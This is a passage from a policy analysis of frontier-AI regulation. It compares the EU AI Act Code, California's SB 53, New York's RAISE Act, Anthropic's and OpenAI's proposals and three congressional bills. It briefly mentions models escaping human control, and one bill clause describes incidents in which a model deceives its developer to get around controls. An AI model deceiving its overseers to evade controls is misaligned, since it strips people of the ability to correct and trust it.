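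Coordination can reduce the danger even if some developers don't take part. It helps most with loss of control, because a few companies build the most capable models, which are the most likely to escape human control. It helps much less against biological or cyber misuse once a capable open-weight model is available. Coordination can also help companies adopt modest measures. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to examine new models before release. A company that allowed 90 days would fall two months behind its rivals unless they all did the same.

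Whether an agreement is a cartel depends largely on its terms. Companies would have little chance to protect their profits under an agreement that set a published trigger, let an independent body decide when they stop and restart, and expired after a few months. The companies could also keep their lawyers' promise not to discuss prices or customers, and let newcomers join at a cost that reflected their size. An open-ended understanding among chief executives to go more slowly would have none of these safeguards, and rivals could not rely on it.

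## What happens to voluntary commitments when they become law?

Competition law may prevent developers from agreeing to pause together, but a legislature can require them to pause. California and New York instead require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but let each company decide what to promise. The European Union also expects a company to hold back a model if the company finds its risks unacceptable.

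### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose AI models. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

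The safety chapter resembles a scaling policy. Each signatory writes a framework, defines the levels of risk it would accept, tests its models against them and reports the results to the EU's AI Office. Measure 4.2 contains a conditional pause. A signatory "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep it off the market or withdraw it.

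California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also follow that framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

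New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a developer publish? | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk; the AI Office gets fuller versions | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
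| Must it follow its own policy? | Yes, if it has signed the Code | Yes | Yes |
| Can the government make it pause? | The Commission can make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both states came close to requiring more. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, with fines of up to $30 million, then dropped the ban in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul. Neither state requires outside audits, but a similar Illinois bill would, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).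 That bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

Anthropic supported all three state measures. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure first, hoping the resulting evidence would help legislators write better-targeted laws later.

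The thresholds in these laws may already be out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold, so the state may not require safety reports on them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and is more likely to cover them. But the EU's rules apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories elsewhere.

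### Did political will fall short?

When Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise in February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that requiring companies to have something like a scaling policy had become a large part of the most promising AI laws, but that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He thought the original plan had overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. In his experience, they cared enormously about which precautions companies could take without slowing down. Hubinger added that scaling policies were by then "extremely unlikely" to turn into the regulation he had counted on.

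One reader replied that the EU Code already provided what Karnofsky said was missing, and quoted Measure 4.2. The reader pointed out that California and New York also make companies follow their own policies, and asked what kind of law would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments.

The Code requires companies to stop in some circumstances. But as Karnofsky says, it doesn't require specific, ambitious safeguards, because each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a lax standard, but the Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe.

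SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. To hold Anthropic to its old policy, a law would have had to prevent the company from changing its promise.

Another critic objected that Anthropic could have helped to create political will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky expected that if one company raised the alarm, it would only look deluded and encourage its competitors.

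Part of this argument is now out of date, because members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The bills followed the summer's security incidents and the chief executives' appeals in September. That supports the critic's view that companies can influence politics, but the incidents probably mattered at least as much as the appeals.

### Why a company might promise less

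Legal enforcement makes a promise more believable because a developer can be fined for breaking it. The law also binds rivals that would never have made the promise voluntarily.

How much more believable a commitment becomes when it is made law depends on the size of the fine. If breaking a commitment would spare a developer a delay costing $1 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would be a thousandth of what the developer saved, so the state has to rely mainly on bad publicity. In the EU, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If it gained €1 billion by breaking a commitment, it would still lose money on average if the chance of the maximum fine was above 83 percent.

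When the law holds a company to commitments it wrote itself, the company has a reason to write weaker ones. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it won't have an ambitious safeguard ready on time. If failure would cost it $100 million in lost reputation, promising the safeguard has an expected cost of $20 million, which the company may accept in order to attract customers and staff. If a fine raises the cost of failure to $1 billion, the expected cost rises to $200 million. The company's lawyers may then prefer it to promise only to "consider" the safeguard.

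There is little evidence that companies have read their commitments more narrowly once those commitments became legally binding. In the most direct example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it would clarify the text. OpenAI may have always intended the narrower reading, but the dispute shows how legal exposure can lead a company to adopt such a reading of its own promise.

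Anthropic's withdrawal came about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which may look suspicious, but Anthropic and Karnofsky attributed it to inconclusive tests, distorted incentives and unreachable standards, not fines. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and still described its scaling policy as voluntary. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic had little legal reason to weaken the scaling policy.

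Separate documents could still have a similar effect in the long run. OpenAI has also written a document specifically for legal requirements, and a company with two documents can keep its strongest commitments in the one that courts won't enforce.

Other changes came too early for SB 53 to explain them. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals dates from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, and many companies were already using phrases such as "may consider". Better evidence would come from comparing large developers' policies with those of companies whose revenue is too low for the state laws to cover. If only the large developers' policies became vaguer after the laws took effect, legal exposure would be a likely cause.

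Legislators can limit the problem by deciding what a policy has to contain. One version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have given a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). A company could still promise only the minimum, but it could not reduce its policy to a list of things it might consider.

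### What Anthropic and OpenAI now want

In June 2026, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that governments should treat frontier models more like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

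In November, he went further and set out five principles for a federal law, which Parekh summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block their release or training.
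- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to build its successor.
- If a model crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, the law would block its training or release.

The last principle would turn the central promise of the 2023 scaling policies into law. Nine months after Anthropic stopped making that promise regardless of what its rivals did, Amodei asked the government to impose it on Anthropic and its rivals alike. This fits Anthropic's argument that a pause is worthwhile only if competitors pause too. But until such a law passes, the company can support the restriction without being bound by it.

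Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit and wants it to prevent recursive self-improvement. It would last 60 to 90 days, compared with 14 days for Anthropic's own.

Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself. A 14-day wait before each would add 12 weeks in total, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which would count as "significant".

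Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so competitors cannot count on them to last.

OpenAI also wants federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that the company published a blueprint for them on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In November, Altman and Brockman had proposed a limit on superhuman intelligence that could stop a model because of its ability alone, even if its developer had good safeguards.

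### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on private organisations to check developers' work. The July version would also have required companies to report incidents outside planned tests in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

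Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues consider close to what the Trump administration already does informally. Like Trahan's bill, it relies on private organisations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The government would set safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require it to keep people in charge of its research, which would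 in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

| Proposal | What would trigger a halt | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A model fails a safety test, or crosses a threshold without matching safeguards | Government or licensed testers block its training or release |
| Amodei's speed limit | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | It waits 60 to 90 days before using the model to build the next one |
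| FRONTIER Act | The government finds a model dangerous | The government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | A model has not yet received approval | The company cannot release it |
| SAFE AI Act | A model fails federal safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary blocks its release |
| SAFE AI Act | A model poses a serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order to stop it |
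| SAFE AI Act | A company's models would improve faster than the government allows | The company has to stay within the limit |

The proposals treat uncertainty differently. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied, as an unproven drug does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company doesn't have to stop until the government acts. When tests are inconclusive, as they often have been for biological weapons, the MONITOR Act could halt a model, but the FRONTIER Act probably would not.

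All of these triggers depend on a company's own models, not on how close or careful its competitors are. Developers subject to American law would therefore not have to make the judgement about competitors on which Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend. But if one company failed a test, a rival with a similar model would not automatically have to stop. The SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities comes closest to slowing every developer at once.

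A law that blocks only releases would still let companies secretly use powerful models to build more powerful ones. Amodei's principles and the SAFE AI Act both address this by covering models that companies use only internally.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If AI is now improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models, it would improve as much in those 18 months as it previously did in three years.

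The bill also has only one Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will need President Trump's signature unless enough Republicans join them to override a veto.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve the industry instead of the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accuses Amodei of seeking something similar. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For instance, compulsory testing and auditing would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. Karpf also thinks Amodei would revise the proposals if they hindered the company.

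Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing of bank supervisors. They may also earn far less than the engineers beside them, which would give them a reason to seek jobs at the company they are supposed to check. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that calling for regulation had led people to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, but he did not answer the charge in detail. His November proposals answer it better. An industry that had captured its regulator would probably want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from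 liability. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points.

Congress has moved in the same direction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

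The speed limit could also hurt Anthropic. If the law defined a new frontier model as Anthropic's own rule does, the wait would apply only to a model that advanced the frontier. It would therefore mainly delay the leading developer, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

The rules as a whole could still favour Anthropic, which already has the evaluators and staff that a newcomer would have to find. Limiting the rules to frontier companies spares small start-ups, but not the few that grow large enough to challenge the leaders.

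A stronger reply to Karpf is to stop leaving the decisions to the companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the companies' calls for regulation but argues that only legislation can make independent monitors compulsory for all of them. The White House has started to press for outside monitoring without a new law. Its SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

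Jacobs wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would answer Karpf's complaint that companies can dismiss the people who check them, because its evaluators would work for the government. But the government would struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer. The private checkers in the other two bills might pay more, but if developers could choose which one to hire, a strict checker might lose business to a lenient one.
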